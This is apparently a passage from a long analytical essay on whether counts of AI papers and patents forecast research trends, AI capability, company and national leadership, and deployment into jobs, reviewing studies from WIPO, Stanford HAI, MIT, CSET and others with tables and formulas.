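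Stanford HAI avoids most truncation by counting patents by grant year and waiting before it publishes. Its 2023 totals for papers and patents hardly changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions, and neither rose, so the 2023 data were probably almost complete when first published. For papers, though, some late additions may have been offset by papers that moved to a later year. But the newest figure is already more than a year old, and the patents in it describe inventions that are older still.

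### Do papers come first, then patents, then products?

A forecaster could put up with these delays if papers reliably came before patents, and patents before products. Stanford HAI describes papers and patents as "different stages in the R&D pipeline". The best-known evidence for AI comes from WIPO's 2019 report, which found that a boom in AI papers began around 2001, about 12 years before the upsurge in patent applications. The ratio of papers to inventions fell from 8:1 in 2010 to 3:1 in 2016. WIPO's *The IP behind the AI boom* takes the falling ratio as a sign of a shift from theoretical research to practical use.

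The ratio means that the number of patented inventions grew about 2.7 times as much as the number of papers in six years. More practical use would produce that result, but so would a greater tendency to patent inventions, and China was subsidising patents throughout the period.

The 12 years also don't measure how long a paper takes to lead to a patent. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 analysis for the Allen Institute for AI, Cady and Etzioni found that Chinese AI papers also began to surge around 2001. The start of the boom WIPO reported may therefore partly reflect the growth of Chinese science. Many of the patents filed after 2013 were on deep learning, which took off in 2012, so the papers behind them were often only a year or two old.

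For a single invention, the data can even reverse the order of events. In Europe an inventor must file a patent application before publishing, and in the US within a year of publishing. If a laboratory files in May 2024 and posts its paper in June, the paper is public immediately, but the application is not published until November 2025. The paper then appears to come 17 months before the patent.

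Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested the sequence on three other technologies. They searched titles and headlines for each technology's name in two databases of papers (one for basic science and one for engineering), in US patents and in English-language news, which stood for practical application. These are the years of the first mention:

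| | Science papers | Engineering papers | US patents | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser cladding (coating metal with a laser) | 1980 | 1981 | 1993 | 2006 |
| Biodiesel | 1992 | 1992 | 1995 | 1992 |
| Blue LED | 1975 | 1976 | 1988 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding followed the expected order. News of biodiesel appeared in the same year as the first papers and three years before the first patent, and news of blue LEDs appeared five years before the first patent. Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the order holds when science drives a technology, as with laser cladding. Biodiesel grew out of conventional methods, and there was demand for blue LEDs long before anyone knew how to make good ones.

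Papers came first or tied for first in all three cases, but three technologies are too few for a general rule. Searching titles also probably dates the patents too late, since patent titles are often vague. The gap between papers and patents ranged from three to 13 years, so a forecaster who was sure of the order still could not have predicted when the patents would come.

Language models do not follow the sequence well either, because papers came first, then products, then patents. Researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022. WIPO found a surge in patent families on large language models between 2023 and 2025. Some of the surge was a change of wording, but most of the patents clearly followed the product.

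### Looking for early signs in the text

A forecaster can look for new connections between the ideas in documents instead of counting the documents. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and colleagues (2025) tried this on 278,625 arXiv preprints and 9,793 US patent applications in *Monitoring Transformative Technological Convergence Through LLM-Extracted Semantic Entity Triple Graphs*. They looked for convergence, which happens when previously separate fields begin to rely on the same technology.

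Their method uses a language model to turn the text into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "retrieval – improves – question answering". Software then groups terms with similar wording and links them in a network. If two topics appear together increasingly often over the years, the method treats this as a sign of convergence. To train and test the extraction step, Sternfeld and colleagues labelled 547 triples by hand, all from one survey paper on language models.

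The approach has an advantage over fixed categories because it takes its vocabulary from the documents, so new terms can be used before anyone updates a list. Sternfeld and colleagues note that a year after ChatGPT's release, OpenAlex and similar databases still had no terms for many of the techniques behind it. Preprints also appear within days, although patent applications still appear after the usual 18-month delay.

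Sternfeld and colleagues report that the method found both established and emerging patterns. But they chose language models as their case, and picked arXiv categories and years to match the period when these models emerged. They selected patents by searching titles and abstracts for "large language model" or its abbreviation, so patents from before the term became common are mostly missing. Finding signs of a technology already known to have succeeded is much easier than identifying it in advance. A forecaster would also need to know how many other topics looked equally promising but did not succeed.

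### When would China pass the United States?

Other researchers have predicted the counts themselves and given dates, so their predictions can be scored. Cady and Etzioni made the best-known prediction for AI. They ranked each year's AI papers by citations, calculated the American and Chinese shares of the most-cited ones, and fitted a straight line to each share over the five years ending in 2018. They predicted that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

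The second prediction was not very bold, because China already had 26.5% of the top 10% in 2018, against 29% for the United States, and the lines crossed in early 2020. The third was for seven years ahead, which makes it a much better test of the method.

Cady and Etzioni used rough rules to assign papers to countries. They counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu, which included the Chinese company Alibaba and would have excluded the Allen Institute itself, which uses .org. They estimated that such errors were small, since less than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation. The citation figures for 2018 were a bigger weakness, because those papers were at most about a year old and their citation counts were estimates from the database.

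Nobody can check the 2025 prediction against the original data, because Microsoft stopped updating the database, Microsoft Academic Graph, at the end of 2021. The closest substitute is Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
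| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| American lead | 31 | 24 | 16 | 5 |

The United States was still ahead for 2024, but its lead had shrunk from 31 papers to five. Extending straight lines through these four years, as Cady and Etzioni did, would put China slightly ahead for 2025. Their date therefore looks about right, but this is not a direct test, because the list has only the top 100 papers and the top 1% of AI papers in 2024 would be about 2,600. China may have passed the United States earlier in that wider group.

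The evidence for the top 50% and top 10% is less direct but favours the forecast. China had 20.6% of all citations to AI papers from 2024, and the United States had 12.6%. The United States could still lead in the top 10%, but a gap that large makes this unlikely. Overall, the forecast direction was right, and the forecast dates were at least plausible.

Some of the change may come from researchers preferring to cite papers from their own country, which Cady and Etzioni planned to examine. If researchers do have this preference, a growing number of Chinese authors would raise the citations of Chinese papers even if the papers' quality stayed the same.

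### Predicting which research topics will grow

Klavans and colleagues made predictions on a much larger scale. They used citation links to group the papers in Scopus into about 100,000 clusters, each roughly matching one research problem. For each cluster, they predicted whether its share of all papers would grow by more than 8% a year over the next three years, measured from its previous peak. Since the total number of papers grows by about 2% a year, the number of papers in a cluster would have to grow by more than about 10% a year to pass this threshold.

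Their score for each cluster combines four measures, with these weights:

- how recent its papers are (0.473)
- how recently its share of all papers peaked (0.292)
- how many of its papers are in 250 leading journals (0.113)
- whether it has started to cite newer work than before (0.100)

To judge the results they borrowed a measure from weather forecasting, the critical success index:

index = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses)

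Klavans and colleagues used an index of 0.25 as their standard for predicting growth in science, as a US intelligence research programme had before them. A forecaster who predicts storms three days ahead is doing well to reach 0.25, for example with one hit for every two false alarms and one miss. In that case, one warning in three is right and half of all storms get a warning.

In computing, 172 of 3,261 clusters grew this fast between 2014 and 2017. The method found 64.5% of them, and 42.9% of its predictions were right, giving an index of 0.35. Picking clusters at random would have been right about 5% of the time. In computer vision and language, the discipline closest to AI, 50.8% of the predictions were right. Of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores, eight grew as predicted, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. The two that did not were household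 appliance monitoring and the energy efficiency of mobile networks.

These hit rates somewhat overstate how well the method forecasts. Klavans and colleagues set the number of predictions at 1.5 times the number of clusters that did grow fast, which nobody could have known in 2014. They also calculated the four weights from the outcomes of the 2013 and 2014 predictions, then reported the results for 2014, so those results were not forecasts made in advance. Using the 2014 outcomes this way probably made little difference, because there were only four weights and over 160,000 observations.

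Future information can also leak into the clusters. If researchers build the clusters in 2018 and use them to "predict" growth from 2014, citations made after 2014 have already helped decide which papers belong together. Klavans and colleagues therefore trusted their older set of clusters more, because they had built it from papers up to 2012 and could test it on later years.

At CSET, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) applied the method to AI in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, using a larger collection that included Chinese-language papers. They identified 600 clusters in which most papers were about AI, and predicted that 161 of them would grow in share by at least 8% a year between May 2020 and May 2023. They made this forecast in October 2020, five months into the forecast period, because papers took about 150 days to enter the database.

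The method did less well in their tests on earlier periods, where the index averaged 0.19 for AI clusters, below the 0.25 standard, and ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. If the method flags as many clusters as really grow, an index of 0.19 means that about a third of its predictions are right, while 0.08 means 15% and 0.43 means 60%. Most of this variation came from the clustering program, which starts from a random seed and sorts the same papers slightly differently each time, so the hit rate from one set of clusters can be badly misleading for AI. Rahkovsky and colleagues think their task was harder than the original one because the merged databases had fewer citation links.

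CSET has since replaced the method with a newer model. According to *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, the July 2026 update uses data up to the end of 2025 to predict growth in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Half of the first forecast year was therefore over before the forecast appeared.

### What a correct forecast of a count shows

Crowds of forecasters have also predicted counts. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has asked its users how many preprints on topics such as reinforcement learning would appear on arXiv over a set period. CSET ran a platform, called Foretell and later INFER, for measurable questions about technology. Questions about counts are popular because anyone can check the answer. But, as with patent totals, a forecaster can do well just by knowing the counting rules. When arXiv restricted review articles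 in 2025, a forecaster who had read the announcement gained an advantage without knowing anything more about AI.

Any of these forecasts should be compared with a baseline that extends the latest growth rate, though that baseline is not always accurate. In the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, AI patent grants grew by 29.6% in 2023 and AI papers by 19.7%. Extending those rates by one year gives about 158,800 patents and 290,600 papers for 2024. The published totals were 131,121 and 257,890, so the forecasts were 21% and 13% too high. A forecaster who predicted the slowdown would have shown skill at predicting the counts.

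The cluster forecasts succeed mainly because researchers keep working on topics that are already attracting others, and their papers take a year or two to come out. In Klavans and colleagues' data, 18% of the larger clusters that were at their peak in 2013 went on to grow exceptionally fast, compared with only four of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier. This pattern is useful to a funding agency that wants to know where researchers are going, and it supports the idea that paper counts are fairly stable over a few years.

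A correct forecast of paper counts is much weaker evidence about where the technology is going. Generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two neural networks against each other, topped Klavans and colleagues' AI forecasts from 2018. Developers of image generators later largely switched to diffusion models. The forecast would still count as correct if papers on the older method kept multiplying, because its target was the number of papers, not whether the method would remain the best.

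## Whether counts predicted AI capability

The best evidence that patents can predict technical progress comes from technologies other than AI. In studies from 2015 on, MIT researchers compared patents with measured progress in about 30 technologies, from batteries to genome sequencing.

### Patents and the speed of improvement

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. If q is a technology's performance, such as the watts of solar power a dollar buys, then

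q = q₀ × e^(k(t − t₀))

where q₀ is performance at a starting date t₀ and k is the improvement rate. With a k of 0.35, performance doubles about every two years, and with a k of 0.07 about every ten. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is the best-known example.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, took 28 technologies with known values of k. They collected the US patents on each from 1976 to mid-2013, and checked which features of the patents went with fast improvement. These are eight of the ten features they tested:

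| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with k | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received within three years, per patent | 0.76 | 0.000003 |
| Average date of the patents they cite | 0.72 | 0.00002 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average publication year | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| All citations received, per patent | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Share of patents cited more than 20 times | 0.38 | 0.043 |
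| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of citations that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.303 |

(The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were no real link.)

The raw number of patents was not a statistically significant predictor at the 5% level. Technologies improved fastest when other inventors cited their patents quickly and when the patents built on recent work.

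The count could still have some predictive value. With only 28 technologies, the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.63, so a moderate correlation is possible. The number of patents per technology also ranged from 154 to almost 150,000, so a few very large fields, such as integrated circuits, may have dominated the result. Benson and Magee tested the total number of patents, whereas people who forecast AI usually cite growth in that number.

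Their best model combined two features and explained 64% of the variation in k:

k = 0.141 × C + 0.0155 × Y − 31.197

In the equation, C is the average number of citations a patent receives within three years, and Y is the average publication year. For the average technology in the sample (C = 2.96, Y = 2000.7), the equation gives 0.23, matching the average measured rate. The coefficients come from Benson and Magee's *Correction* (2016). The original article rounded 0.0155 to 0.02, and its figures imply that the same technology would double its performance in less than a month.

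Benson and Magee also report that their two strongest features can predict progress up to 12 years ahead. They base this on similar correlations from older patents, but they compared those patents with the same improvement rates (k), some of which describe progress that had already happened. The performance records for eight of the 28 technologies end before 2001, according to the dates in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020). The aircraft records end in 1975, a year before the first patents in the sample.

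The method therefore gives a forecast only if each technology keeps improving at its past rate. That assumption may be reasonable for ranking technologies, but AI forecasters often want to know whether progress is about to speed up or slow down, which a method that assumes a constant k cannot predict.

### Measuring a patent's place in the network

In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) later tested several predictors of improvement rates on 30 technologies, repeatedly fitting each predictor on some technologies and checking it on others. The most reliable predictor was the centrality, within the whole citation network, of the patents that a technology's patents cite. It explained 64% of the variation in improvement rates.

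A patent's raw centrality is the number of citation paths that pass through it. If three paths lead into a patent and four lead out, 12 paths pass through it. Older patents and those in heavily cited fields would automatically score well, so the researchers compared each patent's raw centrality with its centrality in 1,000 shuffled versions of the network. For example, if patent A cites B and patent C cites D, a shuffle may make A cite D and C cite B, as long as the years and technology classes match. The researchers then ranked each patent against others from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1.

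Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, applied this approach to 5.1 million US patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015, which they sorted into 1,757 technologies. Leaving out a correction term, their formula is

k = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

where X is the average centrality of the technology's patents. An X of 0.5 gives a k of about 0.15, and an X of 0.8 gives 1.0. Because X is in the exponent, small errors in it matter a lot. Raising X by just 0.05 raises k by 36%.

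In Triulzi and Magee's data, the estimate from patents is within a factor of two of the measured rate of improvement for 21 of the 30 technologies. One of the largest errors is for electronic computing, the closest of the 30 to AI. Its estimated k is 1.02, which means performance doubles every eight months, but its measured k is 0.33, a doubling about every two years. The formula was fitted to these same technologies, so estimates for new ones could be worse.

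Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in a technology explained only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* reported that this number was not a strong indicator of faster improvement. The finding is weaker than it looks because the rates were estimated from centrality, and the shuffling removes much of the effect of a field's size. Benson and Magee's test is better evidence against the raw count because it used measured rates.

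### What the patents implied about AI

The centrality method correctly predicted that software would improve quickly. The 20 fastest-improving technologies in Singh and colleagues' study all involve software. One has the patent code G06N, though its 123 patents are mainly about presenting information on the web.

It did less well on computer vision. The closest match among the 1,757 technologies combines image analysis with digital watermarking and has an estimated k of 0.42, about the same as semiconductor devices. At that rate, performance would double every 20 months. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses an estimate that the efficiency of computer vision software doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022, a k of 0.92.

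Neither paper compares these two figures, which measure slightly different things. The patent figure includes many patents on older methods, while the nine-month figure covers only better algorithms, not faster chips. Including chips would make actual progress look even faster, so the patent figure probably understated it by more than half.

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, applied the method to AI directly. They found nearly 20,000 US AI patents granted up to September 2020 and estimated a rate for each technique and each application. Some of the results were:

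| | Estimated k |
|---|---|
| **Techniques** | |
| Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 |
| Multi-task learning | 0.86 |
| Logic programming | 0.73 |
| Neural networks and deep learning | Below average |
| **Applications** | |
| Generating text | 1.96 |
| Predictive analytics | 1.38 |
| Dialogue | 1.20 |
| Speech processing | 0.72 |
| Robotics | 0.59 |
| Computer vision | 0.47 |

Using patents from before ChatGPT, the method ranked text generation first among applications and dialogue close behind, which looks impressive in hindsight. But investors who followed its ranking of techniques would have missed the most important development in the field, neural networks, which underlie both applications. The method ranked them below average and well below rule-based learning. Rezazadegan and colleagues argued that deep learning might run short of computing power.

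In this case the raw patent count was a better guide than average centrality, because neural networks had far more patents than rule-based learning. One possible reason is that inventors in many industries add a standard neural network to a product. Other inventors rarely build on such patents, so these patents lower the technique's average centrality even though they show that it is useful.

The study doesn't show how well centrality works for AI. Rezazadegan and colleagues point out that AI has no agreed measure of performance, so nobody can check their estimates as Benson and Magee checked theirs. They also give an example of why counts alone can mislead. Their data include 2,493 patents on wind power and 1,769 on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), yet Triulzi and Magee's measured rates show MRI improving about five times as fast.

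### Counts as a measure of research effort

Economists also use counts to estimate how much progress a given amount of research will produce. A common model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the efficiency of a program, so the left side is its growth rate. I is research effort, which people often measure by counting researchers, papers or patents. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology improves, and θ is a constant.

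If A and I both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I, the right side must stay constant, which requires λ × g_I = β × g_A. The returns to research, r, are therefore

r = λ ÷ β = g_A ÷ g_I

If r is 2, research effort that grows by 10% a year eventually produces technology that improves by 20% a year.

Now suppose the count overstates effort. As with labelling errors, a constant overstatement does no harm to the growth rate, and so none to r. But if the overstatement itself grows, at a rate g_m, an analyst will calculate

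measured r = g_A ÷ (g_I + g_m)

which is too low. For example, if real effort grows by 20% a year and the technology by 40%, r is 2. If researchers also start splitting their work into more papers, so that the count grows by 30%, measured r is only 1.33.

The analyst's forecasts will still be right as long as the inflation continues, because 1.33 × 30% is 40%. If the inflation stops, the count grows by only 20% and the forecast drops to 27%, although the technology is still improving by 40%. Companies that stop publishing cause the opposite error, because the count grows too slowly and the estimate of r is too high.

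Such errors can change the conclusion as well as the estimate of r. In growth models of this kind, an r of 1 is the cutoff for hyperbolic growth, in which progress keeps accelerating. If the technology in the example grew by 24% a year, the true r would be 1.2 and the measured r would be 0.8.

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer vision using the number of authors in OpenAlex with papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Their central estimate is 1.44, with a 90% range from 0.82 to 2.42. Dividing the two growth rates gives 1.45, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 89% a year for a decade. Part of that growth probably came from existing vision researchers taking up deep learning after 2012. If real effort grew half as fast, r would be about 2.9. Erdil and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of input, and note that narrow counts grow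 especially fast when a field is new.

They are more critical of patents. A change in patent law can change the number of patents without affecting research. Because the technology does not respond, the model will wrongly show that effort has little effect. Researchers have also used patents to measure what research produces. A table of earlier estimates in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) includes several from "patent equations". A rise in patents could therefore reflect more effort, better results or neither.

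Showing that measured effort predicts progress at all is also surprisingly hard. Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to US productivity and an estimate of the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. They could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The two series rise together so closely (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent years would for separating the effect of effort from the growing difficulty of research. Worldwide AI patents and AI capability have both risen for most of the past 15 years, so a high correlation between them would be equally uninformative.

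The clearest link between effort and progress was in computer chess. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, effort was measured by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. This measure helped explain the program's progress (p = 0.004) and slightly improved predictions for the last fifth of the data. But test runs are closer to computing power than to papers or patents. Cause and effect may also run both ways, because developers may run more tests when a project is going well. Researchers similarly move into fields just after a breakthrough, in which case papers follow progress.

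### AI counts and capability over time

Some studies, such as one by Hötte and colleagues, define improvement in AI as growth in the number of AI patents. Data from recent years allow a rough check of that assumption. The best available measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one scale.

| Measure | Recent change |
|---|---|
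| AI patent grants worldwide (Stanford HAI) | Up 29.6% in 2023, 8.2% in 2024 |
| AI papers (Stanford HAI) | Up 19.7% in 2023, 6.3% in 2024 |
| US AI patent grants (IFI CLAIMS) | Down about 7% from 2023 to 2025 |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Up about 14 points a year since September 2024 |

Growth in the counts fell sharply while AI models kept improving, although nobody designed these series to be compared. In *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

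The delay between filing and grant makes this worse for the counts. If patenting ran ahead of capability, slower filing in the early 2020s should have led to slower progress by the middle of the decade, and it did not. (A slower patent office could also explain part of the fall in grants.)

Slower growth in patents does not necessarily mean slower progress. Worldwide grants were still rising in 2024, and in Jones's model, a constant amount of research keeps improving a technology, though by a shrinking percentage each year. Singh and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others which found that technologies kept improving exponentially even when their patents did not increase exponentially. This makes the AI figures less surprising, but it is also a reason not to forecast progress from the growth of a count. A few yearly changes are too little data to rule out a weak or delayed link between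 counts and progress.

Counts of narrower categories may do better. IFI CLAIMS found that applications on agentic AI rose by 59% worldwide in 2025 and by 137% over two years. Given the 18-month wait before publication, inventors must have filed many of these in 2023 and 2024, before software agents became as capable as they are now. The filings might have helped a forecaster who could see them immediately, but by the time they were published, the agents had been released too. IFI CLAIMS also chose its search terms in hindsight, after "agentic" had become a common word.

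### Companies with many patents and companies with leading models

Differences between companies are even harder to reconcile with the counts. These are IFI CLAIMS's figures for AI patent applications in 2025:

| Company | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 | 2,162 |
| Google | 671 | 1,672 |
| Microsoft | 585 | Not given |
| Huawei | Not given | 1,822 |
| OpenAI | 27 | Not given |
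| Anthropic | 7 | Not given |
| Alibaba | 4 | Not given |
| DeepSeek | None | None |
| xAI | None | None |

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of its index. OpenAI and Anthropic had 34 US patent applications between them, 5% of Samsung's total. DeepSeek, whose model unsettled the stock market in early 2025, had none in any country. Anyone who used patent counts to predict which companies would build the best models would have picked Samsung and Huawei and overlooked Anthropic.

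Google is an exception because it ranks near the top for patents and also develops leading models. But it would probably file many AI patents even if its models were mediocre, because it has large businesses in search, phones and advertising. Alibaba's low figure, by contrast, understates its patenting because it leaves out patents filed in China.

The newer companies may also just be late to file. IFI CLAIMS published its figures in July 2026, when most applications filed after January 2025 were still unpublished. Its 2025 totals must therefore consist mainly of older applications, filed when Anthropic and OpenAI were much smaller. DeepSeek and xAI were founded in 2023. The newer companies' counts may well rise, but the patents would then appear after these companies had built competitive models, too late to be a leading indicator. Some companies also prefer secrecy, so their counts may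 never catch up.

Worldwide patent totals did not predict the recent pace of AI progress either. They could in principle predict progress in the whole field even though company counts do not show who will achieve it, because a company's patents can contribute to someone else's models. Samsung makes memory chips, and Nvidia, which leads IFI CLAIMS's ranking for agentic AI with 225 applications worldwide, makes the processors that many developers use for training. Benson and Magee found that about 90% of the citations in a technology's patents go to patents outside that technology, so inventions clearly spread.

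### Patent shares and national capability

A country's AI patent count can also be a poor guide to its AI capability. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2023, China received nearly five times as many AI patents as the United States but produced only a quarter as many notable AI models. The comparison is imperfect because deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and a single model can matter more than thousands of patents.

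The counts predicted the direction of change correctly. China's share of patents rose, and Chinese developers have since narrowed the gap in model quality. But the counts would have misled a forecaster about timing. China already received almost three times as many AI patents as the United States in 2022, yet the two highest-scoring models were still American in November 2026. If patent counts do predict which country will lead, they do so more than four years in advance, and nobody has established how much more.

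The number of highly cited papers was a better guide, since the United States led on that measure in 2023 but its lead was shrinking. This fits Benson and Magee's finding that citations predict improvement better than raw counts do, although data from two countries over a few years is very weak confirmation.

### Computing power, test scores and expert forecasts

Forecasters can use other indicators, such as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as compute increases. No one has found such a relationship for patents. Every strong model also needs a great deal of compute, including those that DeepSeek and xAI built without patents.

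Compute also has weaknesses as a predictor. Outsiders often have to estimate it because developers now disclose less about their largest models. A forecast based only on compute also misses gains from better algorithms. At the rate Erdil and colleagues use for computer vision, three years of these gains are equivalent to a 16-fold increase in compute, so they could matter as much as buying more chips.

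The simplest alternative is to extend the trend in test scores. A forecaster who added 14 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index would have been slightly too low in November 2026, but would have predicted continued rapid progress. This method needs no assumption about how patents or papers turn into capability, but it can't predict when the trend will end. A count that changed before capability did would be valuable for that reason. However, the slowdown in AI patents and papers would have led forecasters to expect a slowdown in capability that didn't happen.

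Scores on a single test are harder to predict. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd, scores 18 months of AI forecasts. It reports that Todd expected AI models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

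Todd scored people's predictions, so the exercise does not test patent or paper counts directly. But most of the forecasts were too low, and lowering them further in 2025 because AI patents and papers were growing more slowly would have made them less accurate.

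## Whether counts predicted AI deployment

Patents are more likely to predict how people will use AI than how capable it will become. US law requires applicants to describe an invention and at least some ways of applying it, so a patent often names an industry, a machine or a task. For example, a patent on finding narrowed arteries in medical images shows that somebody expects hospitals to want the technology, though it reveals little about the limits of AI.

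However, a patent records a possible use that may never be adopted. Language models have also weakened the link between patents and uses. A teacher can plan lessons with a general chatbot even if nobody has patented an AI lesson planner, so much deployment may not show up in the patents for that field.

### From patents to job adverts

The largest study of how patented technologies spread is by Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*. They used job adverts as a sign of deployment, and worked in four steps:

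1. They listed the two-word phrases in about three million patents by US inventors, filed from 1976 to 2014, and removed phrases already in use before 1970.
2. They kept phrases whose patents had at least 1,000 citations in total, adjusted for field and year. They then used Wikipedia to separate technologies from problems ("greenhouse gases") and business terms ("performance metrics").
3. They gave each technology an emergence year, the first year in which it had 100 citation-weighted patents and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years.
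4. They searched roughly 200 million US job adverts from 2010 to 2019 for the phrases.

This produced a list of 1,286 technologies and 51 million job adverts that mention them. In a check of 1,000 adverts, 91% of the mentions concerned something the employee would do, so the adverts are a reasonable guide to which technologies companies use. They miss companies that adopt a technology without hiring, and technologies so familiar that employers no longer mention them.

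Job adverts for new technologies start out concentrated in a few cities and spread slowly. At the average rate, they would take more than 50 years to be spread as evenly as other jobs. Adverts for jobs using a technology spread about two and a half times as fast as those for jobs developing or producing it, although the software that sorted the adverts into these two groups was right only about two-thirds of the time.

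Machine learning is one of the technologies in the study. These are its figures beside some others:

| Technology | Emergence year | Job adverts, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 1985 | 1,832,787 |
| Facial recognition | 1986 | 25,109 |
| Machine learning | 1992 | 491,252 |
| Smartphone | 2001 | 910,856 |
| Social networking | 2003 | 244,610 |
| Self-driving car | 2007 | 18,641 |

Patents on machine learning took off about two decades before most companies had any use for it, but a forecaster could not have done much with this early warning. All six technologies had passed the same patent test, which did not indicate how long each would take to spread or how widely. Smartphones were widespread within about ten years of their emergence year, while self-driving cars had produced few jobs after twelve. The technology called machine learning also changed, so what companies were hiring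 for in 2019 was mostly not what inventors were patenting in 1992.

Nobody could have used this rule in 1992 to tell that machine learning had emerged, because it requires five more years of growth. Kalyani and colleagues also smoothed the yearly counts by averaging each with those of the two years before and the two years after. The calculation for 1992 therefore needs patents filed up to 1999, and it also uses citations received up to 2018.

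The number of patents was a weak guide to how many jobs a technology would create. Kalyani and colleagues grouped the technologies by how many times companies had discussed them in earnings calls, the regular conference calls between executives and investors:

| Earnings calls mentioning the technology | Average patents | Average job adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 7,682 | 141,634 |
| 10 to 99 | 4,287 | 26,128 |
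| Under 10 | 3,005 | 1,165 |

The top group has about 120 times as many adverts per technology as the bottom group, but only 2.6 times as many patents. A forecaster comparing technologies with 3,000 and 7,700 patents would hardly have guessed that their adverts differed so much. Weighting patents by citations seems to help, since Kalyani and colleagues report a strong correlation between citation-weighted patents and adverts.

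An earlier version of the project looks more favourable to patents. In *The diffusion of disruptive technologies*, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2021) followed 29 technologies, including AI, and found a correlation of 0.80 between a technology's share of patents and its share of earnings calls, and of 0.81 between earnings calls and job adverts. But these correlations compare the same years, so they don't show that patents moved first. Bloom and colleagues also selected phrases that companies mentioned at least ten times as often in their peak year as in 2002. This excluded technologies that inventors patented heavily and businesses then ignored, which are the false alarms a forecaster most needs to know about.

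### Which jobs the patents pointed to

Other researchers have used patent text to forecast which jobs AI would affect. In 2020 the economist Michael Webb compared the titles of AI patents with descriptions of job tasks, looking for verb-noun pairs that appeared in both. For example, if many patents are about detecting tumours, which is one of a radiologist's tasks, the method counts radiologists as exposed to AI.

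Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* presented the results to policymakers as a precise and objective account of what AI could do at work or might soon be able to do. It reported a dataset of 16,400 patents and 8,000 word pairs. A later report, RAND's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Force* (2023), matched patents to tasks and found that nearly all US occupations were exposed to AI patents. Because a forecast that covers nearly every occupation can hardly be wrong, the useful information is which occupations are more exposed than others.

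Matching word pairs causes some odd errors, because it can't tell a data bank from a bank that lends money. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*, tried to avoid this by comparing whole passages. They took 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States from 2015 to 2022, and roughly 18,000 tasks from the US government's database of occupations. A language model turned each task and each patent's title and abstract into a list of numbers. For a task with list a and a patent with list b,

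similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. Septiandri and colleagues found the most similar patent for each task and counted the task as affected if that similarity was above the 90th percentile. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are affected. Cardiovascular technologists, who help to diagnose heart disease, came top with 16 tasks out of 25, or 0.64.

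Because the threshold is a percentile, the method will label about one task in ten as affected however much AI is about to change work, so it can rank occupations but can't predict how much of the economy AI will change.

Some of the matches are also wrong. People who operate computer-controlled machine tools enter changes to the machine's program. The closest patent to this task was about recording changes to a computer network in a blockchain, with a similarity of 0.837. A much better match, between driving industrial trucks and a patent on unloading trucks autonomously, scored only 0.830. The published results are also inconsistent in places. Septiandri and colleagues report that patents affect 47% of software developers' tasks, which should put developers in the top ten, but they are missing from the published top 20.

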